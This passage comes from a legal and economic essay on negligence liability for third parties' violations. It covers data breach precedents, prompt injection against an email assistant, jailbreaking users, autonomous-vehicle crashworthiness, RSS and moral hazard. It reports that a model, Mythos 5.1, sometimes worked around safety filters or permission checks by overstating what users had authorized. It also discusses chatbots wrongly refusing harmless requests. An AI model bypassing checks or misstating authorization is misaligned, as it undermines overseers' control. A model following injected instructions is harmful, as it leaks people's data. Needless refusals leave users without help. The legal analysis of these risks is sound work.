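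Section 14 applies only to a defendant who failed to guard against the *specific* risk of an intentional wrong. Bublick explains this with an example from the Restatement, in which a driver deliberately rams another car and a defective airbag fails to inflate. The airbag's maker owes only its own share, because airbags are meant for accidents in general. Bublick objects that if the same car had slid on ice and hit a tree, the maker would have owed the whole loss for the same defect and the same injury.

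For AI systems, this limit separates two kinds of carelessness. A developer that does nothing to make its model resist hidden instructions has failed to guard against a specific intentional wrong. A developer whose model often sends files to the wrong address has created a general risk, even if an attacker later exploits it.

### Lessons from stolen data

Data breach lawsuits are the nearest precedent for prompt injection, because in both cases a careless company lets an unknown criminal reach other people's information. In *Dittman v. UPMC*, which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court decided in 2018, employees of a medical group alleged that thieves had taken the records of all 62,000 current and former employees and used them to file fraudulent tax returns. The employees said the group had failed to encrypt the data properly or set up adequate firewalls.

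Two lower courts threw out the negligence claim. One reasoned that a third party's crime is normally a superseding cause and that requiring costly security was unnecessary "when there was no true way to prevent data breaches altogether". The Supreme Court held instead that an employer must take reasonable care of data it stores on an internet-accessible system. Hunton Privacy Blog's *Supreme Court of Pennsylvania Ruling on Common Law Duty* (2018) notes that the hackers' crime did not relieve the group of liability, because the group's own alleged conduct had created the risk. The case was at an early stage, so the court had to assume that the employees' allegations were true.

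*Dittman* also removed an obstacle that many prompt injection claims would face. Courts often refuse to compensate negligence victims for purely financial losses, as opposed to injuries or property damage. The court allowed such claims in Pennsylvania where the duty exists independently of any contract, but courts elsewhere may not.

*In re Sonic Corp. Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*, a 2021 case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, is closer to a dispute between an AI developer and a deployer. In 2017, hackers stole payment card data from 762 Sonic drive-in restaurants using login details that Sonic had issued to Infor, a supplier of payment systems. Sonic had left the remote connection permanently open and had not required a second form of identification. It blamed Infor, and the two companies disagreed about who should have monitored the connection and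 changed the password.

Applying Oklahoma law, the judge held that Sonic had a duty to guard against hackers because its own actions had exposed others to a high and recognizable risk. The law firm Severson quotes his test for whether the hack was a superseding cause, under which Sonic would have to show that the hackers acted independently of its poor security, that their acts were enough by themselves to cause the theft, and that the theft was not reasonably foreseeable. He left all three questions to a jury. A company that connects an AI assistant to its email today would struggle to show that an attack through hidden instructions was not reasonably foreseeable, because official warnings about such attacks are easy to find.

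A claimant's case looks stronger if someone turned a safeguard off. Poremba (2014), in *Target Found Negligent in Data Breach Prevention*, quotes a Minnesota judge who said that alleging the retailer Target had purposely disabled a security feature was enough to state a negligence claim. The judge let the claim go ahead but did not find Target negligent, despite the article's title.

Juries don't always put most of the fault on the criminal. Lewis Roca's *Escrow Agent Found 100% Liable for Wire Transfer to Cybercriminal/Imposter* describes an Arizona case, *Mago v. Arizona Escrow & Financial Corp.* An impostor broke into the email account of Mago, who was buying a Subway franchise, and sent new payment instructions from an address that imitated the sellers' by replacing "rn" with "m". The escrow agent holding the money for the sale emailed Mago about the change, and he confirmed it. The agent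 never telephoned the sellers.

The jury put 100% of the fault on the agent and none on the impostor or Mago. An appeals court upheld the verdict because Arizona law required jurors only to *consider* everyone's fault. *Santelli* and *Mago* suggest that a criminal's share can fall almost anywhere from 0% to 97%, which makes it a poor basis for deciding how much a victim collects.

### An assistant that sends a client's files to a stranger

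Suppose an accountant uses an AI assistant that can read and send email. A software company, the deployer, built the assistant on another firm's model. By default, the assistant asks for confirmation before sending anything, but the accountant found this annoying and turned it off. The accountant asks for a summary of new messages. One of them, from a stranger, contains hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and sends the stranger a client's tax files. The stranger uses the files for fraud, and the client loses $100,000.

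The client did nothing wrong. The attacker acted deliberately, and each of the other three may have been careless.

The deployer has the most to explain because it let an assistant that reads mail from anybody send files to anybody. David C recommends a principle that other security specialists had discussed online: a model handling text from an outside party should have no more power than that party. A stranger cannot send the accountant's files, so an assistant reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

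The developer's fault depends on how its model compares with others and on what it told the deployer. A developer that tested the model thoroughly, published the results and warned against this kind of use might bear no fault.

The accountant owed the client a duty to keep the files confidential, but the client still has to show that a confirmation request would have prevented the loss. A request that displayed an unfamiliar address next to the client's name probably would have, but an accountant in a hurry might have clicked "yes" if it only asked whether to send an email.

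Suppose the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the attacker, 15% to the deployer, 5% to the developer and 10% to the accountant. The last column is for the case where section 14 covers the deployer and the developer but not the accountant.

| Party | Share of fault | Owes under several liability | Most the client can demand under the Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 70% | $70,000 | $100,000 |
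| Deployer | 15% | $15,000 | $85,000 |
| Developer | 5% | $5,000 | $75,000 |
| Accountant | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The amounts in the last column overlap, and the client cannot collect more than $100,000 in total. The attacker's figure there comes from another section, which makes intentional wrongdoers liable for an entire loss if it cannot be split into separate injuries.

If nobody finds the attacker, the client collects at most $30,000 under several liability. Under section 14, the client can collect the full $100,000, with $10,000 from the accountant and the rest from the deployer and the developer. If those two divide the attacker's $70,000 in proportion to their own fault, the deployer pays $67,500 in total and the developer $22,500.

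Section 14 also makes the result depend much less on how angry the jury is with the attacker. If the jury assigned 97% of the fault to the attacker, as in *Santelli*, and 1% to each of the other three, the client would collect $3,000 under several liability but $100,000 under section 14.

Section 14 might cover the accountant too, but the accountant can argue that switching off confirmation requests created only a general risk, as the defective airbag did. The requests catch all kinds of mistakes, including ordinary misaddressed emails. This argument would be weaker if the settings page had warned that the requests were there to stop hidden instructions. Such a warning would help the deployer, but it could let the client demand up to $80,000 from the accountant instead of $10,000.

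The client might not need section 14 in California. Gordon Rees' *California Increases Potential Liability Exposure in Multi-Defendant Cases* explains that defendants there are jointly liable for all economic damages, including money lost to fraud. Each pays only its own share of non-economic damages such as distress, but an intentional wrongdoer cannot use other people's negligence to reduce what it owes.

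Contracts may change who finally pays. According to secureagentics, Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to cover claims arising from their use of the model's output, and OpenAI's terms are structured similarly. In the example, terms like these could let the developer pass its $22,500 on to the deployer. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out that contracts between businesses and vendors do not bind consumers, so these terms would not reduce the client's claim.

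Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share. The email example is a fairly good argument for putting the deployer first instead, because the deployer chose what the assistant could read and send, and could have prevented the loss without improving the model.

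### If no model is immune

Prompt injection may never go away, which gives both sides an argument. A claimant can argue that the attack was foreseeable, so it cannot be a superseding cause. A developer can reply that a design is usually defective only if a safer one was feasible, and that every language model has this weakness.

The reply does not account for the fact that one model can be safer than another even if neither is completely safe. A carmaker can't avoid liability for weak brakes by pointing out that no brakes are perfect. If the Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 figures are comparable, the older model obeyed attackers about five times as often, so a deployer that kept using it for risky work would have had an obvious alternative. The claimant would still have to show that the newer model would probably have resisted the particular email. That may be easier to test than most questions of this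 kind, because an expert can give the same email to both models hundreds of times.

*Dittman* is also unlikely to help the defence. The lower court relied on the argument that no one can prevent every breach, and its decision was overturned. A dissenting judge on that court had already answered that a duty of care can be worth imposing even if it does not prevent all harm. *Dittman* does not settle how much care is reasonable when the flaw is in the technology itself.

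For most AI assistants, the answer will probably depend more on permissions and confirmations than on the choice of model. David C advises assuming that an attacker can make the model misuse any tool connected to it, and then limiting the tools with ordinary software that does not rely on the model's judgment. Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to argue that an agent was defective because it did not require human approval for high-stakes actions. Tool limits and approval requirements are safer designs in the legal sense even if no safer model exists.

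Anthropic's September report contains some evidence for putting the limits outside the model. Anthropic monitored internal use and found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. No attacker was involved, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. But if a model sometimes gets around a faulty check without any encouragement, a deployer should make sure the check works.

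Strict limits make an AI agent less useful. The Record reports that one proposal mentioned in the NCSC article would, by its author's own admission, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Someone who wants an assistant to answer routine mail gets little from one that cannot reply to strangers. A court would have to weigh that loss against the danger, and the balance depends on the task. An assistant that drafts replies for a person to send keeps most of its usefulness, so giving it unrestricted access to client files would be hard to defend.

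David C also suggests that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. American courts rarely condemn a whole category of product that has no safer version, so a claim that the deployer should have offered no assistant at all would be hard to win. A claim that the deployer should not have connected one to a payroll system or a hospital's records is narrower and more promising. The user of an ordinary email assistant could reasonably accept risks that a hospital should not take with its patients' data.

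A small company might have believed before the NCSC's warning that a good filter would solve the problem. That belief has been harder to excuse since, particularly because David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

### The jailbreaking user

A developer has a more attractive defence when the attacker is its own user. It can argue that the user knew the rules, deliberately got around them and hurt a third party, so only the user should pay.

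Courts would certainly hold the user liable, and they would probably reject any attempt by the user to blame the developer for letting the jailbreak work. Bublick mentions an Alaska case in which a convicted killer could not sue a gun's manufacturer over his prison sentence on the theory that a defect had made the gun fire. The victim may still have a claim against the developer.

The rule for careless strangers also applies to criminals. Under section 449 of the Second Restatement, a crime does not end a defendant's liability if the likelihood of that crime was one of the hazards that made the defendant careless. An Indiana appeals court took the same view of a gun merchant who broke a law restricting sales and whose customer then killed someone. The merchant could not use the murder as an excuse because the law was meant to prevent that risk.

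Anthropic says some safeguards in its models are aimed at misuse by "bad actors", including people who want help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. Like terms of use that forbid self-harm, these safeguards suggest that the company expected some people to attempt what it prohibits. But they are also evidence of care, and a determined user's success does not prove that the developer was careless. The victim would have to identify something the developer should have done differently, such as fixing a known way around the safeguards.

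Comparisons with a company's earlier models could help with that. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1, but it reported that Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another of its models. If a user lied about having permission and then hurt someone, the victim's lawyers would want to know why the new model was easier to fool.

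The general rule that nobody has to stop a third person's wrongdoing may also protect the developer, depending on what the system did. The care provider in *Graves* fell under an exception for special relationships, in that case between an employer and its employee. A model that writes a fraudster's messages arguably contributes actively to the fraud. A company that fails to tell the police about a suspicious conversation has a better argument that it had no duty.

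The developer's best defence may be that its model was not a factual cause of the crime. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic responded to a researcher's claims about jailbreaking Fable 5 by saying that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general information from public sources. If a criminal could have found the same information just as easily with a search engine, the crime would probably have happened anyway and the developer would owe nothing. The defence is weaker when an AI agent carries out the attack, because an unskilled criminal may have been unable to commit the crime without it.

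If the victim does prove negligence and causation, section 14 could be expensive for the developer. Suppose a user jailbreaks an agent and uses it to steal $100,000 from a stranger's bank account, and the jury assigns 90% of the fault to the user and 10% to the developer. The developer would owe $10,000 under several liability and up to $100,000 under section 14. It could then try to recover $90,000 from the user. It may be able to identify the user from account records, but a thief who has spent the money will not be able to repay it.

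## Designing systems to withstand other people's violations

In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), a federal appeals court held that carmakers must take reasonable care to limit the injuries collisions cause, whoever starts them. A head-on collision had driven the steering shaft into Erling Larsen's head. Carmakers used to argue that they had no duty to design for crashes because cars are not meant to crash, and GM said it owed Larsen nothing because the steering assembly had not caused the collision. Judge Floyd Gibson rejected both arguments because collisions are a foreseeable part of driving.

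Another appeals court had sided with GM two years earlier, in *Evans v. General Motors*. A Nebraska case, *Friedrich v. Anderson*, describes both rules. Under *Evans*, a car only had to be fit for its intended use and free of hidden defects. Under *Larsen*, the maker must design for foreseeable use, which includes the occasional crash, but doesn't have to make the car accident-proof or foolproof. Courts almost everywhere adopted the *Larsen* rule, which lawyers call crashworthiness or, as in *Polk v. Ford Motor Company*, the second collision doctrine. The claim over Kirk Daly's door latch was a crashworthiness claim.

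Foreseeability alone would make the duty almost unlimited. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), the court observed that drivers had already found nearly every conceivable way to wreck a car, so almost any accident is foreseeable. It said the important words in *Larsen* were "unreasonable risk". The case involved a Volkswagen minibus that hit a pole, and its flat front gave the people in the front seats little protection. The passenger lost the case, largely because the flat front also gave the minibus its room.

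### Who pays for the added injury

In a crashworthiness case, one cause starts the crash and at least one other makes the injuries worse. In the Florida Supreme Court's *D'Amario v. Ford Motor Company* (2001), a car whose driver was allegedly drunk and speeding hit a tree and caught fire, badly injuring a young passenger. The claim against Ford concerned only the fire, but Ford wanted the jury to weigh the driver's fault against its own.

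The court refused. As Roth (2004) explains, even a drunk driver who caused the first collision was left off the verdict form, and in return the maker was liable only for the added injury. Florida's legislature reversed this in 2011. According to a note to the current statute on the Florida Senate's website, *D'Amario* is a minority view and the new law overrules it retroactively. Florida juries now consider the fault of everyone who contributed to the accident. They may also hear that the driver was drunk, which *D'Amario* had generally prevented, according to a Florida Senate summary of the bill.

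Suppose a crash alone would have caused a passenger a $20,000 loss, and a fire caused by a defect adds $80,000. The jury assigns 75% of the fault for the added loss to a drunk driver and 25% to the maker. The maker owes $80,000 under *D'Amario* but only $20,000 under the 2011 law, which leaves the passenger to get the rest from the driver. If the injured person is the drunk driver, Florida's 51% bar would probably now defeat the claim, however bad the defect was.

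The argument for the 2011 law is that the fire would not have happened without the drunk driver, and that the fire in Ford's car hardly makes the driver less to blame. But the objection about incentives raised in *Daly* is stronger here, because crash protection is meant for people who crash, often through their own fault. Suppose a fuel cut-off costs $30 a car and would prevent burns that cost an average of $80 a car. A maker that expects to pay for all the burns will fit the cut-off, but one that expects to pay for a quarter of them would save only $20 a car and may leave it out.

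The same dispute would arise if an AV responded badly to someone else's violation. With the earlier figures for the Cruise crash, the *D'Amario* rule would have required Cruise to pay all $40,000 for dragging the pedestrian, instead of $30,000.

*Crashworthy Code* (2019), by Ohio State University law professor Bryan Choi, proposed extending the doctrine to software. Large programs always contain errors, so Choi thinks it is pointless to hold developers liable for every failure they did not prevent. He argues that courts should ask only whether the developer built in adequate ways of tolerating faults, so that a failure does limited damage. For Cruise, that would mean examining how the robotaxi was designed to behave after an impact, without judging the rest of its software.

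### A formula for reasonable care

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, tried to express the duty of care mathematically in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from the fact that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot escape if the drivers around it decide to hit it. But a car can avoid causing crashes and allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

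RSS has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. The first rule depends on this minimum distance between two cars going the same way:

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as $B$. The rear car accelerates at up to $a$ until it responds, then brakes at only $b$. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before stopping, and the last gives the distance the front car covers. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

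Suppose both cars are doing 20 meters per second (about 45 mph), the response time is half a second, and $a$, $b$ and $B$ are 2, 5 and 8 meters per second squared. The rear car needs a gap of 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 meters. A human driver who takes a second and a half to respond needs about 60 meters. These values are illustrative, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the actual ones.

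The choice of $B$ matters because a cautious setting can make a car useless. If $B$ is infinite, the car must assume that any vehicle ahead could stop instantly, and the required following distance grows from 29 meters to 54. In heavy traffic, other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

In this model, a road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to respond properly to the danger. Under the fifth rule, if another driver has misbehaved and the AV can avoid a crash without breaching its duties to anyone else, it must do so. An AV that fails to do so is also responsible. This resembles the last clear chance doctrine, except that the first wrongdoer remains responsible. Read literally, the rule could even require a stopped robotaxi with a clear road ahead to pull forward when a car approaches too fast from behind, a duty that tort law would be reluctant to impose.

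RSS is lenient about unexplained stops. The front car's main duty to the car behind is to brake no harder than $B$. If an AV stopped in its lane for no reason, braking at 6 meters per second squared, the driver who hit it from behind would normally be solely responsible. NHTSA took a different view of Zoox's braking, and a jury might too. The model also doesn't assign percentages of fault, so it can't be used to divide the loss when both sides are responsible.

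RSS also doesn't settle the argument about the child in Santa Monica. An RSS car may assume that hidden pedestrians will not run out faster than some set speed. If the assumed speed is low, Waymo's 17 mph was fine, but if it is high enough to cover a running nine-year-old, the car should have slowed down. Someone still has to choose the assumed speed, but at least they can choose it before a crash, when hindsight cannot influence them.

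*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that cars following the RSS distance rules will not run into the car ahead. The proof covers every combination of speeds the model allows, but it cannot show that real drivers fit its assumptions, such as never braking harder than $B$.

Regulators have adopted something close to the fifth rule. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that drive a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver looks away. Such a system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and must avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. The regulation sets numerical thresholds for some violations. If another car cuts in while traveling 10 meters per second more slowly, the system must avoid hitting it if at least about 1.2 seconds remain before impact, provided the sideways movement was visible beforehand.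 The system must also cope with a pedestrian who walks out in plain view.

Two industry standards are less specific. IEEE 2846 lists the kinds of assumption developers should make about other road users but does not set their values, and under ISO 21448 developers should consider foreseeable misuse. None of these documents binds an American court, and the United States is not a party to the UN agreement behind Regulation No. 157. A claimant could still use the regulation as evidence that a safer design was feasible, because carmakers have sold cars that meet it.

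### Putting the software in the responder's place

Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes are the most direct evidence of how much an AV can do about other people's violations. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and could use 72 of them. An outside engineering firm worked out how everyone involved had been moving, without knowing what the reconstructions were for.

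The researchers called the party who made the first surprising move the initiator and the other party the responder. They then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. They timed the software's approach so that the two vehicles would still have collided if neither had reacted. Otherwise, the crash could have disappeared for trivial reasons, such as the software arriving at the intersection a little later than a speeding human had. The other driver never reacted in the simulations. The researchers ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

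As the responder, the software avoided 32 of 39 crashes, the 82% mentioned earlier. Its success depended heavily on the situation:

| Situation facing the software | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian without right of way or walking in the road | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver running a red light | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Other intersection conflicts | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
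| Cyclist or head-on vehicle | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle approaching from behind | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In each of the four less severe crashes, someone turned left across the software's path at the last moment. In the best case, the impact speed fell from 39 mph to 13 mph. The software could do nothing about being hit from behind, which fits the many rear-end collisions in Waymo's real crash records.

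The software avoided 32 crashes, and in 20 of them it needed only ordinary caution, such as easing off early, rather than hard braking or swerving. That supports Koopman's view that a careful driver prevents many crashes before fast reactions become necessary.

These results probably make the software look better than it is. The human drivers in the sample had all been in fatal crashes, and drivers who avoided similar crashes never entered the records, so almost any attentive driver would have looked good by comparison. The reconstructions relied on police files and left out most of the surrounding traffic. The simulated sensors performed at their average level, although a real crash may happen because the sensors are performing worse than usual. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise a deeper problem with simulators. If new software occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers,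 such as phantom braking, a simulator that doesn't model their confusion will miss the resulting crashes.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, later compared the software with a model of a human who is always alert and always looking at the danger, which no real driver is. In the 16 conflicts they examined, the software prevented 12 crashes and the model driver prevented 10. The difference is small, but the software also left a lower risk of serious injury in every case.

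The model driver starts the conflict at the AV's speed and position. The comparison therefore shows which reacts better, but not whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly. Koopman made the same objection to Waymo's estimate for Santa Monica.

Waymo also tests its software on a much larger set of conflicts, which *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes as a representative sample of those it might reasonably meet as a responder. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticizes methods that choose tests just by searching for collisions, because they don't separate crashes the AV should have avoided from crashes nobody could have avoided. It calls for a standard of reasonable driving that does not depend on the system under test. A court needs such a standard too, because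 failing to avoid an unavoidable crash is not evidence of a bad design.

### When caution causes a crash

Protecting against one person's violation can expose a car to another's. Understanding AI describes a Zoox vehicle in a left-turn lane that braked because an oncoming car "accelerated abruptly". Another vehicle rear-ended the Zoox, and the test driver reported an injury. A second Zoox stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a driver turning left, and a scooter rider who had entered against the light swerved and hit the Zoox's back corner. Each stop might have prevented a worse crash, but the reports don't show whether it did.

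An AV can also cause trouble by obeying the law too strictly. Human drivers cross a solid line to get around a fallen branch or mount a curb to let an ambulance pass. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, point out that American guidance, British legislation and UN rules all expect AVs to comply with traffic law. They ran three experiments, published in January 2026, to see how people in Britain judge an AV that uses its discretion.

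Participants read nine short illustrated stories. In each, a vehicle faced a problem such as a pedestrian stepping out, a runaway trailer or a slow cyclist. Half the participants were told that an AV was driving, and the rest that a professional driver was, both with perfect safety records. In the first experiment (129 people), the vehicle legally crossed a broken white line. In the second (152 people), it illegally crossed double solid lines. The vehicle then either hit another road user, such as a car backing out of a driveway, or narrowly missed it. Participants rated the blame from 0 to 10.

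When the maneuver was illegal, participants blamed the AV more than the human driver (4.54 versus 3.86). When it was legal, they blamed the AV more only in emergencies, perhaps because they expected a machine to react faster. The outcome affected blame much more than who was driving. Average blame for an illegal maneuver was 5.49 when it ended in a collision and 2.90 when it ended in a near miss, although the vehicle had done the same thing in both cases and the outcome depended on luck.

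In the third experiment (171 people), the vehicle stayed in its lane and braked or waited. People blamed the AV more than the human for this, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply wanted machines to follow rules. So a developer may face extra blame whichever way it programs the car, at least if things go wrong.

Participants rated imaginary events, and the extra blame they gave the AV was fairly small. The bad outcomes in the third experiment included some as minor as traffic jams, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the second. British law is a little more flexible than the stories suggest, since a driver may cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear.

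American negligence law gives developers more guidance than public opinion does. Courts generally excuse breaking a safety rule when obeying it would have been more dangerous. A driver who swerves over a solid line to miss a child would usually be excused if the other lane looked clear, but not one who crosses it to save 20 seconds behind a cyclist. A developer could reasonably program its cars to cross the line in the first case but not the second, and log what the cars detected at the time.

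### When protective design is owed

*Larsen*, *Dreisonstok* and the usual test for a design defect suggest that a developer should have to protect people against someone else's violation if that kind of violation was foreseeable, if a feasible design would probably have prevented or reduced the harm, and if its side effects were acceptable. No court has put these conditions in quite this form.

The first condition is usually easy to meet, so the outcome usually depends on the other two. Without them, anyone who crashed could blame the carmaker for leaving out a device that would have saved them, a risk raised in a 2016 commentary for defence lawyers on JD Supra. Side effects include new crashes, lost usefulness and harm to people the safeguard was not meant for. They have to be judged over all the occasions when the safeguard would operate, not just the one that led to the lawsuit.

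Passengers who open a door into a cyclist are a good test of whether a system can withstand other people's violations. Understanding AI's earlier review of Waymo included three such crashes, and two of them were among the seven crashes that caused significant injuries. A taxi company knows that passengers forget to look. Waymo already plays a warning when someone is approaching, but a rider complained that it sounds like the car's other notifications. One injured cyclist sued, alleging that the car had parked illegally and given no alert, which Waymo denied.

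A louder and more distinctive warning would cost little and annoy few people, so Waymo probably has a duty to provide one if the present warning often fails. It probably also has a duty not to stop beside a bicycle lane when there is a better place nearby. A lock that held the door shut until the cyclist had passed would be more effective, but it could trap a passenger in a burning car or with a threatening companion. A lock that released on a second, firmer pull might solve that, and whether Waymo has a duty to install one would depend on how well it worked in tests. The passenger would still be partly at fault for ignoring a clear warning.

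The Scottsdale case is harder because, according to Waymo, the teenager opened the door at 35 mph. Few passengers do that, though a service that carries unaccompanied teenagers should expect some recklessness. The car could keep its doors locked at speed, but this raises the same worry about emergencies. It is not clear that any braking could have kept the wheel off his foot once he was out.

The eight minutes the car then spent on his foot are easier to judge. They count as a second injury in the *Larsen* sense, and the teenager's recklessness is a poor excuse for it. The Cruise crash showed why the car shouldn't just drive off, so it needs to detect what is under it or quickly reach a person who can. A remote worker with a camera view and a way to move the car a few inches might have been enough.

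### The same trade-off in assistants

An AI assistant that treated every email as an attack would be very safe but of little use, like an RSS car with $B$ set to infinity. Limits that guard against hidden instructions also hinder honest users.

Confirmations work best when they are rare. Suppose the accountant in the earlier example sends 60 emails a day, three of them to new addresses. Many people would tire of approving all 60 and switch the requests off. Asking only about new addresses would interrupt the accountant three times a day, and would still have caught the message that sent a client's tax files to a stranger. It would miss an attacker who had taken over a colleague's account, so the most sensitive files might need confirmation whatever the address.

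Choi's idea of limiting the damage also applies to AI assistants, which could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes or keep deleted files for a month. These measures interfere very little with normal work, so a deployer that left them out would struggle to argue that their side effects were unacceptable. Restoring a file undoes its deletion, but nobody can take back a secret once a stranger has read it, and a ten-minute delay is useless if no one checks the outbox.

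A chatbot refusing a request is like a self-driving car stopping in the road. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter blocks 90 of the dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones. That is 999 harmless requests refused, or about 11 for every dangerous request blocked. This trade-off is clearly justified if the dangerous requests are for help with a biological weapon, but clearly not if they are for rude limericks.

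Some wrong refusals do harm. A parent who asks how many of a certain tablet would poison a toddler may have just found an open bottle, and a chatbot that refuses because the question mentions poisoning has failed someone who did nothing wrong. A better design would tell the parent to call poison control immediately and explain which symptoms are urgent, which is feasible and gives almost no help to someone planning a poisoning.

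Before release, developers can test a filter on dangerous requests and on innocent ones that resemble them, measuring how often it misses the former and blocks the latter. If a jailbreaking user later hurts someone, the results would show whether a stricter setting was available and how many honest users it would have turned away. Neither a developer's count of blocked attacks nor a claimant's evidence of the one that got through would be enough to establish whether the developer's choice was reasonable.

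## Whether protective design makes other people less careful

A car that always brakes for people in the road protects those who step out by mistake, but it may also encourage others to step out on purpose. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because something else reduces or pays for the consequences. George McGee, who expected Autopilot to intervene if he made a mistake, is one example. If the effect is large, a developer could argue that courts should require less protection in the design, because people's added carelessness will offset the safety benefit.

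### The cheapest mix of care

Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, an unfinished working paper for the Hoover Institution, starts from the standard economic model of accidents. An injurer and a victim can each take care, which costs them something and makes an accident less likely. The best outcome for society minimizes the cost of both sides' care plus the expected harm:

$$p(x_i, x_v)\,H + w_i x_i + w_v x_v$$

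Here $x_i$ and $x_v$ are the amounts of care the injurer and the victim take, $w_i$ and $w_v$ are the costs per unit of care, $H$ is the harm from an accident and $p$ is its probability. Each side should keep adding care until another dollar spent on care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

Suppose an accident between a pedestrian and an AV causes $100,000 of harm. Each year, taking care costs each pedestrian $400 in time and effort, and protective design costs the developer $600 per pedestrian. These figures are invented.

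| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 2% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Pedestrian only | $400 | 0.8% | $800 | $1,200 |
| Developer only | $600 | 0.7% | $700 | $1,300 |
| Both | $1,000 | 0.5% | $500 | $1,500 |

Human care alone is cheapest, although it does not lead to the fewest accidents. Adding protective design would cost $600 and prevent only $300 of expected harm.

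### Why both negligence rules work in the basic model

In the basic model, courts know how much care each side should take and can see whether it did. Under either contributory or comparative negligence, if only one side is at fault, it bears the whole loss. Each side therefore has a reason to be careful if it expects the other to be. The two rules give different results only when both sides are at fault, which never happens in the model because both sides respond to the incentive.

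In the example, the developer is not at fault for leaving out a design that costs more than it saves, so pedestrians bear their own losses. A careful pedestrian faces a total cost of $1,200 and a careless one $2,000, so pedestrians take care.

Strict liability also works if careless pedestrians cannot recover. The developer then compensates careful pedestrians, who pay only the $400 for their care, while careless ones get nothing and have an expected loss of $2,000. Without that rule, pedestrians would recover in full whether or not they were careful, so they could save the $400. The developer would then install the protective design, raising the total cost from $1,200 to $1,300. Talley therefore expects trouble in states that do not reduce product claims for the victim's fault.

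That concern is probably exaggerated for physical injuries. The model treats compensation as perfect insurance, but hardly anyone would accept being hit by a car because someone else will pay for the injury.

### Errors, hidden behavior and people the law cannot deter

In practice, courts often cannot tell whether a victim was careless. A pedestrian who glanced at a phone, for example, may leave no evidence of it. Suppose the developer is strictly liable, a court would discover a pedestrian's carelessness half the time, and a jury would then assign the pedestrian 30% of the fault. Under this comparative negligence rule, a careless pedestrian would bear on average 15% of the $2,000 expected harm, or $300, which is less than the $400 cost of taking care. Under contributory negligence, the pedestrian would bear $1,000 on average, so taking care would still be worthwhile. The two rules are therefore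 no longer equivalent when courts miss some carelessness. Better evidence, such as an AV's video, would bring their effects closer together.

Courts also misjudge developers. If juries, with hindsight, treat every missing safeguard as a defect, a developer will install the $600 design even where human care would have been cheaper. A developer that cannot predict what juries will decide may do the same.

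The law cannot deter some people at all. Small children don't know the rules, and very drunk people can't follow them. Let $f$ be the share of people who will be careless whatever the law is. For each of them, protective design cuts the total cost from $2,000 to $1,300, a saving of $700. For each of the others it raises the total from $1,200 to $1,500, an extra cost of $300. The design is worth having when

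$$700f > 300(1-f)$$

which means when $f$ is above 30%.

Courts could easily overestimate $f$, because careless people have more accidents. If 30% of people were careless and cars had no protective design, that 30% would have about 52% of the accidents. So a judge who noticed that half of all injured pedestrians had been careless could not conclude that half of all pedestrians are careless.

The 30% threshold also assumes that careful people stay careful after the developer adds the design. They have little reason to, because their $400 of care would then prevent only $200 of expected harm. If they all stopped, the total for each would be $1,300, just $100 more than before the design, and the threshold would fall to 12.5%. In this example, moral hazard strengthens the case for protective design. It reduces the safety gain, but these people's accident rate would still be lower than before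 the design (0.7% instead of 0.8%).

But if people started taking new risks, such as running in front of cars because they trusted the cars to stop, and the chance of an accident rose to 1.5%, the total would be $2,100, which is worse than if nobody took any care. Evidence about moral hazard therefore needs to show how much people's behavior changes, as well as whether it changes.

### Hazards the design does not cover

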